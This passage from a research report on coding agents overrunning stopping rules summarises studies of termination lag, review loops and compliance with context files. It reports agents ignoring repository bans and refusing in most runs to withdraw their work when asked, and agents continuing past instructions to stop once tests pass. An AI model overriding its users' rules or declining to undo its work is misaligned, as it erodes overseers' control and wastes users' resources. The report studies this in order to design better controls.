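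But the agents rarely followed the bans. None declined to contribute unprompted, and with the ban in the context file, only GPT-5.5 declined, in three of thirty runs. When the researchers pointed out the ban and asked the agents to withdraw their work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in seven of thirty cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to extend their work and resist instructions to undo it. They also say more capable models resist more, but the evidence for this is slight. In their fairest comparison, which ran two OpenAI models in the same harness, the stronger model withdrew its work in none of thirty cases and the weaker model did so in two, a difference that could easily be chance.

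These poor results may not carry over to stopping rules, because the situations differ in two important ways. In the experiment, the user asked for a fix that the repository's rules prohibited, so the agent had to disobey one or the other. In a review loop, the task and the stopping rule usually come from the same person. Withdrawing a contribution also means throwing away finished work, while an agent that stops after its second clean review loses nothing.

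Leaving a step to a human is closer to a stopping rule, because the agent only has to pause. Here too, all four agents failed every time without help, and after feedback only DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied, in three cases out of nine. But each agent had only nine or ten valid runs, and nine failures out of nine are compatible with a true success rate as high as 34 per cent. The study gives good reason to suspect that agents are worse at holding back than at doing extra work, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would run a sixth review.

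### What might cause the decline

The simplest reason agents break a rule is that they never read it. Yang and colleagues found that agents that had to find the rules themselves opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs. Dang and colleagues told their agents where the guidelines were and asked them to look, but the agents tried to fetch them in just 29 per cent of runs and obtained any of the text in 13 per cent. When the researchers put all the rules into one local file, agents opened it in 92 per cent of runs, and compliance rose by about 9 percentage points.

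Supplying the text of the rules improved compliance, so unread rules are a proven cause of violations. They are only a small part of the problem, because agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules with the file available. The benefit varied widely between types of rule. Compliance with commit conventions rose from about 62 to 89 per cent, but compliance with rules on matters such as disclosing AI use rose only from 18 to 29 per cent. A stopping rule in the prompt or the root context file reaches the model anyway, so an agent that breaks it must do so for some other reason.

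Long sessions may make agents more likely to break rules. Besides the decline in MTAC-IFBench, Ding and colleagues found that most models were less likely to pass every check in longer interactions. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in long ones, so the decline isn't inevitable. But the link with length is only a correlation, since hard tasks take longer and may also make rules harder to follow.

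Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came closer to an experiment by deliberately lengthening tasks, either inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. They measured length as the fewest actions needed to complete a task, so an agent's detours didn't count. In more than 3,100 runs, planning errors and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, came to dominate as the tasks grew. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and robots, but no programming projects. A longer task gives the agent more to do as well as more to read. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to keep the task and the rules the same and add only irrelevant material to the context window, which none of these studies did.

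More rules make a perfect record less likely, as the arithmetic shows, but it is less clear whether each additional rule also makes the others harder to follow. In MTAC-IFBench the list of rules and the transcript grew together, so their effects are hard to separate, and only the longer projects reached turns nine and ten. Rules in the policy file faced the same growing list and transcript as rules in user messages, yet compliance with them fell much less. Length and crowding therefore can't be the whole explanation. How a rule reaches the model, or whether later messages keep changing it, must also matter.

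Compaction could explain part of this difference, since Claude Code then restores the root context file in full but the messages only in summary. Wen and colleagues don't report how often compaction occurred or whether compliance fell after it, but they do provide indirect evidence. They also ran eight of the models in a second harness, OpenCode, which manages context differently. Most did worse there overall but declined less over the session. Between the first two turns and the last two, Qwen3.5-27B dropped by 18 percentage points in Claude Code and by 7 in OpenCode. The researchers credit OpenCode's context management, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways, so it is still unknown how often compaction makes coding agents break a rule.

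The evidence that agents break stopping rules because they count poorly is also only indirect. Agents often missed exact quantities in MTAC-IFBench, which the researchers attribute to weak tracking of the project's state. But they didn't ask the agents how many steps they had taken or test whether a running total helped. An agent could also count five rounds correctly and still start a sixth, despite a five-round limit. A count in its final report might help show whether it miscounted or ignored the limit, but the study doesn't examine this.

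The evidence on superseded instructions is a little better, because the benchmark compares replaced rules directly with new ones. It shows that replaced rules fare worse, but not why. If old text does interfere with new, this could also affect a review loop where the user never changes the rule, because the loop's own counts go out of date. For example, the transcript may say "one clean review so far" in round three and "no clean reviews in a row" in round four, and the agent has to use the second statement and disregard the first.

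Training may also lead agents to break rules. Yang and colleagues suggest that coding agents resist bans because their training never rewards them for stopping and treats "I should not contribute here" as a failure. That would fit their results and OpenAI's account of a persistent model that behaved in unexpected ways. But they present this as a hypothesis, and propose that developers test it by training a model with rewards for justified refusals. The four agents in their study differ in too many respects to show what training contributed.

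### What a direct test would need

None of these studies told an agent to stop after two clean reviews in a row and recorded the round in which it stopped. Perhaps the closest is a rule in MTAC-IFBench that requires the agent to check its code with ESLint, a JavaScript linter, and fix errors until none remain. That stopping condition is much easier to follow because the linter determines what counts as an error, a single clean result is enough, and there is no cap to track.

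A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. A script could play the reviewer and return a fixed series of findings, such as 3, 1, 0 and 0 blocking problems, so that the correct final round was known in advance. The harness's log would record when the agent stopped. Researchers could then repeat the series with one change at a time: forcing a compaction after round three, supplying the round number with each review, adding ten unrelated rules, or padding the transcript with irrelevant output. If supplying the number prevented most of the overruns, poor counting would be the likely cause. If agents still ran a fifth review after being given the correct count, there would have to be another cause.

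## Work that continues after the task is solved

Two studies from November 2026 came close to such a test, though without a review loop. They measured how long coding agents keep working after their code is correct. The agents had no rule telling them when to stop, and the researchers used hidden tests to find the step at which each agent solved its task.

### The gap between solving and stopping

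Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, divide a run into steps, each consisting of one reply from the model and whatever command or edit follows from it. F is the first step after which the code passes the hidden tests, and S is the last step of the run. The termination lag is the difference:

TL = S − F

An agent that has a correct patch (a set of code changes) at step 20 but doesn't stop until step 50 has a lag of 30 steps, or 60 per cent of the run.

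To find F, the researchers placed a logging program between the agent and the model. It saved the state of the code before each call to the model. After the run, they ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct version. The agent never received the results, so the measurement couldn't influence what it did.

Their core experiments tested two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, in the OpenHands harness on the 500 Python issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 300 tasks of its multilingual counterpart. SWE-bench Verified is a standard benchmark built from real GitHub repositories. They also ran two commercial models on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives medians for the runs that ended with a correct patch.

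| Model and benchmark | Lag in steps | Lag as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 6 | 36% |

The harness doesn't seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran Qwen3-Coder in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness that offers only a command line, the median lag was 12 steps, or 37 per cent of the run. A fifth model, Seed-OSS-36B, also kept working after its first correct patch on the harder SWE-bench Pro, although it solved few of those tasks.

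The percentages make short runs look worse than they are. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct patch by step 9, so ten more steps took up over half of its run. Even a careful programmer would need a few steps to run the tests, review the changes and submit the work. Laguna-XS.2's 57 extra steps are harder to explain that way. Later steps also take more compute, because the model receives a longer transcript each time. By the end of a typical Laguna-XS.2 run on SWE-bench Verified, the transcript was 78 per cent longer than when the patch first became correct.

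Most agents found the fix quickly. In 82 per cent of the Qwen3-Coder runs on SWE-bench Verified that ever reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code was already correct. Across the settings for which Cim and colleagues report this figure, it ranged from 38 to 82 per cent.

### What agents do with the extra steps

Agents spent most of the lag checking their work. Running tests, writing extra test scripts and building the project accounted for 48 to 63 per cent of the steps. Reading files, searching the repository and reviewing their changes took another 15 to 29 per cent. Further edits to the source code made up 2 to 6 per cent, except with Seed-OSS-36B, where they reached 19 per cent. In a typical Qwen3-Coder run with a lag of 16 steps, the agent spent about ten steps on checks and three on reading, and often didn't edit the source code again.

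But even a few edits can break a correct patch. Of the runs that reached a correct patch, 61 to 96 per cent kept it correct to the end, depending on the model and benchmark. In another 3 to 31 per cent, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. In the remaining 1 to 8 per cent, the agent broke it and submitted code that failed. Both open models had this outcome in 8 per cent of such runs on the multilingual tasks.

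Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, found similar cases among 914 failed runs in which the agent, running in the SWE-agent harness, had edited the right functions but submitted an incorrect patch. In 97 of them, an earlier edit resembled the developers' own fix, and the agent later overwrote or corrupted it. Resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier code worked. Only five of the earlier patches were identical to the developers' fix, and all five passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them. Cim and colleagues give a better estimate of how often agents lose a working fix, because they tested every version instead of comparing its text with a reference.

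Their figure covers only what happens after the patch first passes the hidden tests, when more work can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. To find out whether continuing is worthwhile, researchers also have to count the runs in which the agent has an incorrect patch and later fixes it.

### Why an agent has reason to keep checking

The agent can't see the hidden tests, so when its patch becomes correct at step F, it has only its own tests and its reading of the code to judge by. No agent could reliably follow a rule to stop at F, so a long lag is not disobedience, and some of it is ordinary care. In the review loop, by contrast, the agent has all the information it needs to know that it must stop once it has had two clean reviews in a row.

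How much this care helps depends on the tasks. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, right or wrong, then rebuilt that state and ran the official tests on it. Compared with stopping there, continuing to work raised the share of correct solutions by 25.4 percentage points on average, and by at least 14.6 points for every model.

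This doesn't contradict the results on termination lag, because Luo and colleagues start counting at the first complete attempt and Cim and colleagues start at the first correct one. An agent can't tell mid-run which it has reached.

The agents' own checks missed about 39 per cent of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 52 per cent of the time. On tasks this hard, a failed check is therefore much more reliable than a passed one. These figures depend partly on the accuracy of the language models that located the first complete solution in each run and classified the outcome of the check.

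Repeating the same weak check doesn't necessarily help. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on an open 30-billion-parameter model audited its own patches several times. Between 78 and 85 per cent of the audits led to no change in the code. The agent solved 184 of 500 tasks this way, compared with 189 in a single attempt without repeated audits, and used 4.6 times as many steps. This suggests that five reviews by the same model in a review loop shouldn't be counted as five times the assurance of one.

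Part of the problem is that an agent can build its misunderstanding of the task into its tests. When Mohsin and colleagues gave the model a fixed collection of right and wrong patches, only 26.8 per cent of the patches its tests accepted were correct. Training the model to write tests that expose faulty code raised this to 41.7 per cent. Both figures depend on how many wrong patches the collection contained, but the improvement shows that better checks are possible without a larger model.

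The hidden tests aren't a perfect standard either. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied patches by 18 recent models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. More than 80 per cent of the patches for SWE-bench Verified added or changed tests, and the agents wrote most of those tests after the fix. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, and the agents' tests caught 22.7 per cent of the bugs that the benchmark's tests had missed. Some of the steps that count as lag may therefore produce tests a maintainer would want to keep. The paper also cites an earlier study, which found that project maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, so a patch that is "correct" at step F may still need work.

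Other checks are redundant. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) of the company PointFive found that prompts demanding strong certainty led agents to make about 1.75 more tool calls after they had succeeded, without solving more tasks. In the most extreme run, the agent reran a passing test suite six times. But on a task with an ambiguous description, a prompt that encouraged the agent to stop early made it skip a requirements file in the repository. Three of five runs then failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five under the ordinary prompt. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, though the skipped file makes a real effect plausible.

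### Stopping when the tests pass

An agent can't recognise step F, but it can detect when its own tests pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues at Huawei (2026) asked what would happen if the run ended when the tests passed. They studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, most in mini-SWE-agent and some in SWE-agent. They switched off the models' extended reasoning ("thinking") where they could, and didn't test the commercial models that most coding agent users rely on.

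They tested stopping rules on recorded runs instead of making new ones. For each run, they restored the repository to its original state and executed the recorded commands again in order, without calling the model. After each command, they saved the patch, scored it with the hidden tests and calculated how much the run had cost so far. This shows what the user would have received and paid if the run had ended at any given command.

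The method works because a rule that only ends the run can't affect what the agent does before that point. It wouldn't work for a change to the prompt, which could alter the agent's behaviour from the first step. The method also requires the replay to reproduce the original run. The final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, but earlier states could still have differed.

Comparing each run with a shortened version of itself also removes most of the random variation between runs. The researchers estimate that detecting a difference of two percentage points in the share of tasks solved takes 56 tasks with replay, but nearly 1,200 with separate runs for each condition, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

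Two main rules were tested. "First pass" ends the run the first time the agent runs the repository's tests on changed code and they pass. "Twice passed" ends it once the tests have passed twice with no edit in between.

"Twice passed" is much like "stop after two clean reviews in a row", but repeating a test adds less than repeating a review. A second review can catch what the first one missed, whereas the same test on unchanged code normally gives the same result. A second pass may still be informative if the agent runs different tests, or because it shows that the agent saw no need for another edit.

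In mini-SWE-agent, 60 per cent of the runs by the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, included a passing self-test, meaning that the agent ran the repository's tests itself and they passed. After the first passing self-test, the agent executed 18 more commands on average, which made up 42 per cent of the cost of those runs. In 80 to 87 per cent of those runs, it submitted exactly the patch it had when the tests first passed.

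In a replication on 386 new runs, the twice-passed rule cut the total cost by 22.8 per cent and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. (Cost here covers the model's input and output, but not the computer time for running tests.) The first-pass rule saved more, between 24 and 31 per cent across the sets of tasks, but lowered the share solved by up to 3.9 points.

Whether a one-point loss is acceptable depends on how certain the estimate is. Before the replication, the researchers specified a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a tolerable amount. They set that amount at two points, so the whole 95 per cent confidence interval had to lie above −2, and it didn't. The rule may well cause a loss of only one point, or none, but the data don't rule out a loss of more than two.

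The sample size probably contributed to this. The researchers estimate that detecting a one-point difference takes about 221 tasks, and the replication had 193. If the rule really causes a one-point drop, that is only one point short of the limit, and the study was slightly too small to detect a gap of that size.

An earlier version of the analysis had passed the test, but its scoring left out edits that were staged in Git (marked for the next commit). Some finished patches therefore looked empty and counted as failures. This made running to the end look worse than it was, so stopping early seemed to lose nothing. When the researchers restored the missing edits, the estimated loss rose from zero to 1.0 point, and the evidence for a harmless rule disappeared.

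### When stopping early loses a solution

Twice passed worked very differently across harnesses. In mini-SWE-agent, it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score by 0.3 points with all runs pooled. In SWE-agent, it lowered the score by 2.8 points and cut the cost by 54 per cent. Yang and colleagues explain the difference with an identity.

Let Q be 1 if a patch passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. For a single run, the effect of stopping early is Q for the patch at the stopping point minus Q for the final patch. This is zero if the rule never applies during the run. It is also zero if the agent would have left the patch alone afterwards. Only runs in which the rule applies and the patch later changes can make a difference, so the average over all runs is

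ΔQ = −r · u · δ

- r is the share of runs in which the rule applies.
- u is the share of those runs in which the agent would later have changed the patch.
- δ is the average benefit of those changes, that is, the share that turn a wrong patch into a correct one minus the share that do the reverse.

In SWE-agent the rule applied in 88 per cent of runs, the patch later changed in 40 per cent of those, and the net benefit was 0.08 per changed patch:

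ΔQ = −0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 ≈ −0.028

The rule would have ended about 340 of the 386 runs early. In about 136 of those, the agent would otherwise have gone on to change its patch, and those changes would have fixed about 11 more patches than they broke. Losing those 11 correct solutions accounts for the loss of 2.8 points.

The same calculation explains the other results. The shares for the two mini-SWE-agent rows in this table are approximate because they come from dividing the reported effect by the reported δ.

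| Model and harness | Runs in which the rule applies and the patch later changes (r·u) | Net benefit per change (δ) | Effect of stopping on tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 35% | 0.08 | −2.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 4% | 0.07 | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 5% | −0.18 | +0.9 points |

Qwen3.6-27B's later changes were about equally useful in both harnesses, but it made far more of them in SWE-agent, where it also ran the tests more often and took nearly twice as many steps. After the tests had passed twice, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it repaired, so ending its runs early slightly improved the results.

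A team can read r and u from its own agent's logs without any hidden tests. Since δ can't exceed 1, the loss can't exceed r·u. If an agent changes its patch after the stopping point in 4 per cent of runs, the loss from the rule can't exceed 4 points. At 35 per cent this limit is too loose to be useful, and the team has to measure δ as well.

A stricter rule can recover some of the lost solutions. In SWE-agent, stopping at the first pass lost 5.4 points, because 24 wrong patches later became correct and only 3 correct ones broke. When the rule required four passes on the same patch, the loss was zero on one set of tasks and 0.6 points on the other, with savings of 35 and 32 per cent. The right number of passes therefore depends on how often the agent makes useful repairs late in a run, and there is no reason to expect two to always be best for reviews either.

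The tests also passed on many wrong patches. In about 30 per cent of the runs in which a rule applied, the patch failed the hidden tests at that point. Even when the agent happened to run the test file the hidden tests belonged to, 28 per cent of its patches were wrong. The user would usually have received faulty code without the rule too, because the agent wouldn't have found the error by continuing. In mini-SWE-agent, 25 to 34 per cent of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that moment, but only 2 to 6 per cent reached a correct one later.

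Some agents rarely run tests that a stopping rule can detect. Qwen3-Coder ran a recognisable test command only 34 times in 230 runs, preferring to check its work with its own scripts, so the rule of stopping after tests pass twice never applied. Counting those scripts as tests works poorly. With Qwen3.6-27B, stopping after one successful script lost 8.7 points, and stopping after two lost 5.7. A plain cap on steps also did poorly, because it stops the agent whether or not the patch works.

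### Telling, asking and teaching

In the replays, ordinary code applied the rule. Yang and colleagues also tried to get the model to stop by itself, which required new runs or new questions to the model. All results in this table are for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent.

| Method | What decides | Tested on | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to submit once the tests pass | The agent | 115 tasks, two runs each | 8.4% |
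| Ask the agent after its first pass | The agent | 439 passing self-tests | Under 1% |
| Ask a separate copy of the model | The copy | 193 tasks, two runs each | 14.0% |
| Twice passed, on the same runs as the copy | Ordinary code | 193 tasks, two runs each | 20.8% |
| Fine-tune the agent on twice passed | The retrained agent | 256 tasks, six retrained models | 30.0% |

Most users write a stopping rule as an instruction to the agent. The standard prompt for mini-SWE-agent ends its list of steps with an instruction to test edge cases. Researchers replaced that step with an instruction to submit as soon as the fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Runs became about one step shorter, and the 8.4 per cent saving fell short of the 10 per cent minimum the researchers had set.

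An external stopping rule, applied to these same runs, saved a further 36 per cent. The agents had written instructions to stop when the tests passed, but a large part of their work still came after that. This is the closest either study comes to measuring an overrun, although the instructions let the agent judge whether the fix worked and which tests were relevant, so an agent with doubts could continue without breaking them. Removing the request to test edge cases made little difference, so the standard prompt can't be the main reason for the extra checking.

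Asking the agent whether it would submit now had even less effect. The researchers added this short question to the conversation at the first passing self-test, and the agent agreed in 6 to 7 per cent of the 439 cases. Mostly it ignored the question and issued its next checking command. In 61 to 72 per cent of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

The long transcript, in which the agent had tested and retested for dozens of steps, might have caused that refusal. So the researchers also asked a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the issue, the current patch and the output of the passing test. The copy was more willing to stop and saved 14.0 per cent, but it still requested more work on 160 of 272 patches that were already correct. Twice passed saved more on the same runs and lost no more solutions than the copy did. (This comparison uses the original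 scoring, without the staged edits.) A model call that judges whether the work is finished can therefore do worse than a program that counts two passes.

To teach the agent when to stop, the researchers took its own runs on 115 tasks and cut them off where the tests had passed twice on one patch. They fine-tuned the model to submit at those points and to carry on as before at earlier ones. The retrained agent then worked without any external rule. Averaged over six training runs that differed only in their random seed, it cost 30.0 per cent less than the original, and its solve rate was 1.2 points lower. The saving was between 28 and 33 per cent in every run. The change in solve rate ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2, and the researchers again couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points.

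Control experiments indicate that the saving came from linking the decision to stop with test results, not from a general preference for short runs. Fine-tuning on the same runs without the stopping examples saved nothing. When the researchers placed the stopping examples at random commands, the agent learned to give up and solved 2.2 per cent of its tasks. When they placed them at realistic times but not at a passing test, its solve rate was about 12 percentage points lower than the original agent's.

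Yang, He and Zhou suggest, in their study of contribution rules, that training makes coding agents reluctant to stop. Fine-tuning can't show where this reluctance came from, but about 200 examples of stopping were enough to change it, while a direct instruction had hardly any effect.

The retrained agent also has the weaknesses of the rule it learned. In SWE-agent, where the "twice passed" rule loses more solutions, fine-tuning cut the cost by 56.9 per cent but lowered the share of tasks solved by 3.2 points. Retrained models may also do worse on unfamiliar code. The six retrained models lost an average of 0.3 points on further tasks from Django and SymPy, the two projects used in training, and 3.3 points on tasks from seven other repositories.

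## Writing the rule into the prompt

Most people try rewording the rule first, since it needs no new code. The instruction to submit once the tests passed shortened runs by only about one step. That result is discouraging, but a more exact rule would leave less to the agent's judgement.

### What the five-round rule leaves open

An agent can read the five-round example in several ways. Suppose round three is clean apart from a minor remark about a variable name. The agent renames the variable, and round four is clean too. Read literally, the rule now requires the agent to stop. But if the user wanted two clean reviews of the same code, the rename reset the count and the agent must run round five. The log doesn't record which reading the user intended, so nobody can tell from it whether a fifth review would be an overrun.

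The wording also doesn't settle who decides that a finding is blocking. By default, it is the agent that will have to fix it.

The wording also doesn't specify whether an agent that finds a bug in round five should hand over a fix that hasn't been reviewed, or stop at once and report the bug. Nor is it clear whether a review that crashes halfway counts as a round, or whether a new request from the user restarts the count.

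This version closes the main gaps:

> One round is one completed review of the whole change. Run at most five rounds.
>
> A finding is blocking only if it names a failing test, an input that causes a crash or a wrong result, or a sentence of the request that the code doesn't satisfy. List anything else as a note, and don't edit the code for it.
>
> After each review, follow the first line that applies:
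>
> 1. If this review and the previous one were clean and the code didn't change between them, stop and report "passed".
> 2. If this was round five, stop without editing and report "limit reached" with the open findings.
> 3. If there are blocking findings, fix them and review again.
> 4. Otherwise, review again without editing.

The order of the lines matters. If the reviews report 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0 blocking findings, the first two lines both apply after round five, and the correct result is "passed". A team might prefer the agent to repair any findings from round five and label the repair as unreviewed, and either policy works if the rule states it.

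A user can check most of these terms. Git shows whether the code changed between two reviews, and anyone can run the named test or input. The user still has to judge whether the code satisfies a sentence of the request, but knows which sentence to read. The agent can still miss a bug or record a real bug as a note.

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend this kind of precision. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, for a 2025 model, advises developers to state stop conditions clearly. It warns that vague or contradictory instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because GPT-5 uses up reasoning trying to reconcile them. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to spell out acceptance criteria and when a coding agent should continue or ask for help. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who has little context, since wording that confuses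 the colleague will probably confuse the model. To test a stopping rule this way, a developer could give the colleague the series 2, 0, 1, 0, 0 and ask in which round the loop ends. None of this guidance comes with a measurement of how much a clearer stopping rule helps.

### Instructions that pull against the rule

An instruction such as "be thorough" can weaken a precise stopping rule in the same prompt. It gives the agent a reason to treat one more review as part of the job, even though it doesn't openly contradict a five-round cap.

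Cursor's developers tested GPT-5 before its release with a prompt that told it to be thorough and get the full picture before replying. That instruction had helped older models, but according to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5 already gathered context without encouragement, and on small tasks the prompt often made it search repeatedly. After the developers softened the wording, the model made fewer unnecessary tool calls.

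*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes a more deliberate test at Anthropic. The company made six flawed versions of a clean prompt for a customer support benchmark, each with one outdated element added. Claude Opus 5 took the added phrases about checking literally. It made a duplicate order lookup on every refund when told to "verify twice", and ran dozens of needless searches when told to "be maximally thorough". With the newer Opus 5.5, removing the added elements cut costs by an average of 9 per cent across the six prompts. Martin gives no separate figure for the two phrases about checking, the tasks weren't programming, and the article promotes the Anthropic tool that removed the elements.

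Vendors' sample prompts can cause the same problem. One of Anthropic's, meant to stop an agent from rushing as its context window fills up, includes the words "Never artificially stop any task early". A sample in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells the agent to persist until it has reached the user's goal. Either could encourage an overrun if pasted next to an early-stop rule. Another sample in OpenAI's guide might instead make an agent stop too soon. It tells the agent to complete the required checks and then repeat tests only if new changes, failures or unresolved concerns justify it. After a clean third review none of those exists, so an agent that applied this advice to reviews might skip the fourth.

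OpenAI advises developers to check context files for such conflicts and to state which instructions take priority. For example, a line could say that the stopping rule overrides any general advice to be thorough, persistent or quick. OpenAI also suggests having the agent name the file and quote the sentence responsible when an instruction file makes it pause or change course. The user can then at least check that the sentence exists.

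### Does the layout of the file matter?

People who write context files often worry about length, where to put an important rule, and contradictions between files. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether these things matter in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", because an internal audit system needed it. A script checked 16,050 functions for the comment. None of the 1,669 functions in the comparison sessions, which had no context file, had the comment, so wherever it appeared in other sessions, the agent was responding to the rule.

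The main experiment used a small web project and five tasks, from adding a button to refactoring a sidebar. Each condition had 50 sessions, ten for each task.

| What varied | Conditions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
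| Number of files | one, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in a second file | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a statistically detectable effect, and neither did the three combinations McMillan tested. For length and contradiction, there is positive evidence of little or no effect. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. These favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction, and by at least 4 to 1 under every alternative set of assumptions.

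The study did not detect an effect of the rule's position or the number of files, but this doesn't show that there is none. The marker appeared 5.9 percentage points less often with the rule on the last line than on the second, and 6.0 points less often with four files than with one. Each difference has a margin of error of about six points, so taken alone it is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about twelve points. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points is therefore too strong. Putting a stopping rule near the top of a single file takes no extra effort and might help a little.

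McMillan's second file told the agent to keep such comments out of function bodies, a plain conflict over one line of code. The experiment didn't test general encouragement to keep checking, such as "be thorough", which affects how much work the agent thinks the task needs. The result on contradictions therefore doesn't show that such encouragement is harmless.

The task, the model and the codebase affected compliance more than layout did. Compliance was 84.4 per cent on the button task and 45.1 per cent on the sidebar task. In the same set-up, Opus 4.6 complied for 54.9 per cent of functions, against 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. On a larger codebase, Sonnet's rate was 56.7 per cent. The rule was unambiguous, yet agents broke it about a third of the time, so removing ambiguity from a stopping rule is unlikely to be enough.

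### The decline within a session

McMillan also found that compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions. Each additional function multiplied the odds of compliance by 0.944, a drop of 5.6 per cent. Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so a compliance rate of 90 per cent means odds of 9. Fifteen functions later, the odds would be

9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8,

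which corresponds to a rate of 3.8 / 4.8, or about 79 per cent.

The real decline was much less steady than this. About two-thirds of the sessions had at least one missing marker, and in half of those the first was missing by the fourth function. Agents usually didn't abandon the rule after the first miss, and 55 per cent of the later functions in those sessions still complied. The decline also varied by task. Based on separate estimates for each task, compliance starting at the same 90 per cent would end at about 36 per cent for a dashboard, 82 per cent for the sidebar and 91 per cent for a login system, where McMillan detected no overall decline. File type explained part of the pattern. Agents kept marking functions in page and layout files, but in the dashboard's component files compliance fell from 98 per cent among the first three functions to 14 per cent late in the session.

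McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline and noticed it while analysing the data, so the finding needs independent replication. The early omissions may have occurred because some agents never properly adopted the rule, and the later ones because the rule lost influence as the session went on. These problems would need different remedies, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

The marker is also a much simpler rule than a stopping condition. It applies the same way to every function, whereas the five-round rule requires the agent to count rounds and make a decision that depends on the results. McMillan expects compliance with conditional and multi-step rules to decline at a different rate. Because each session had a single prompt, the study doesn't show what effect compaction or further user messages would have.

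### What a context file costs

A context file can lengthen a run. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study led from ETH Zurich, tested four combinations of model and harness on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from less popular Python repositories. It compared runs without a context file, runs with a model-generated file and, on the new tasks, runs with the developers' own file.

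Generated files raised the cost by 20 per cent on SWE-bench and 23 per cent on the new tasks. The share of tasks solved fell by 0.5 and 2 percentage points respectively, but both drops could be due to chance. The developers' files raised the cost by up to 19 per cent. They also raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 points, though this too could be due to chance.

Costs rose largely because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. Agents used uv, a Python package tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. (This is a more lenient test than McMillan's, since an agent can use a tool once and still ignore the instruction the next time.) A context file full of advice on testing and exploration therefore gives the agent more to do before it stops, and the agent has to weigh any stopping rule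 in the same file against that advice. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements the repository doesn't already document.

The evidence on running time and token use is mixed. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and others in which an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6 per cent less running time and 16.6 per cent fewer tokens. The file's instructions probably matter more than whether the file exists.

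### Keeping the count in view

Several techniques aim to put the rule and the current count in front of the model at the moment it decides.

One option is to restate the rule every round. This keeps it near the end of the model's input and restores it after a compaction. McMillan recommends having the harness repeat important rules during a session but didn't test this. The related evidence is mixed. In the study of contribution rules, agents ignored a clause in a file but acted on it when it was repeated as a correction. But three OpenAI models wrote slightly worse code when security advice came with every instruction instead of only the last.

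Anthropic suggests putting reminders into the user's messages in very long conversations. For one recent model, its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a temporary system message that a program can send along with tool results. Each new copy removes the earlier one from the model's view, so the model reads only the latest. Anthropic uses this for other instructions, such as making several tool calls at once, but it would also suit a count of rounds. An outdated count, such as "One clean review so far", would disappear when the program sent a new one. The program would have to track the count, though.

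The agent can also keep the count in a file. After round three of the original example, the file might contain:

`{"round": 3, "blocking": [3, 1, 0], "clean_in_a_row": 1}`

The file survives compaction, and anyone can use the list of findings to recount the consecutive clean reviews. Anthropic recommends structured formats such as JSON for this kind of record, and says that starting a fresh context window and having the model read its saved progress can work better than relying on compaction. This too is guidance, with no published comparison. The agent can still fail to update the file, and it can record a review that never happened. The file should also stay outside the change under review, or each update will look like an edit to that change.

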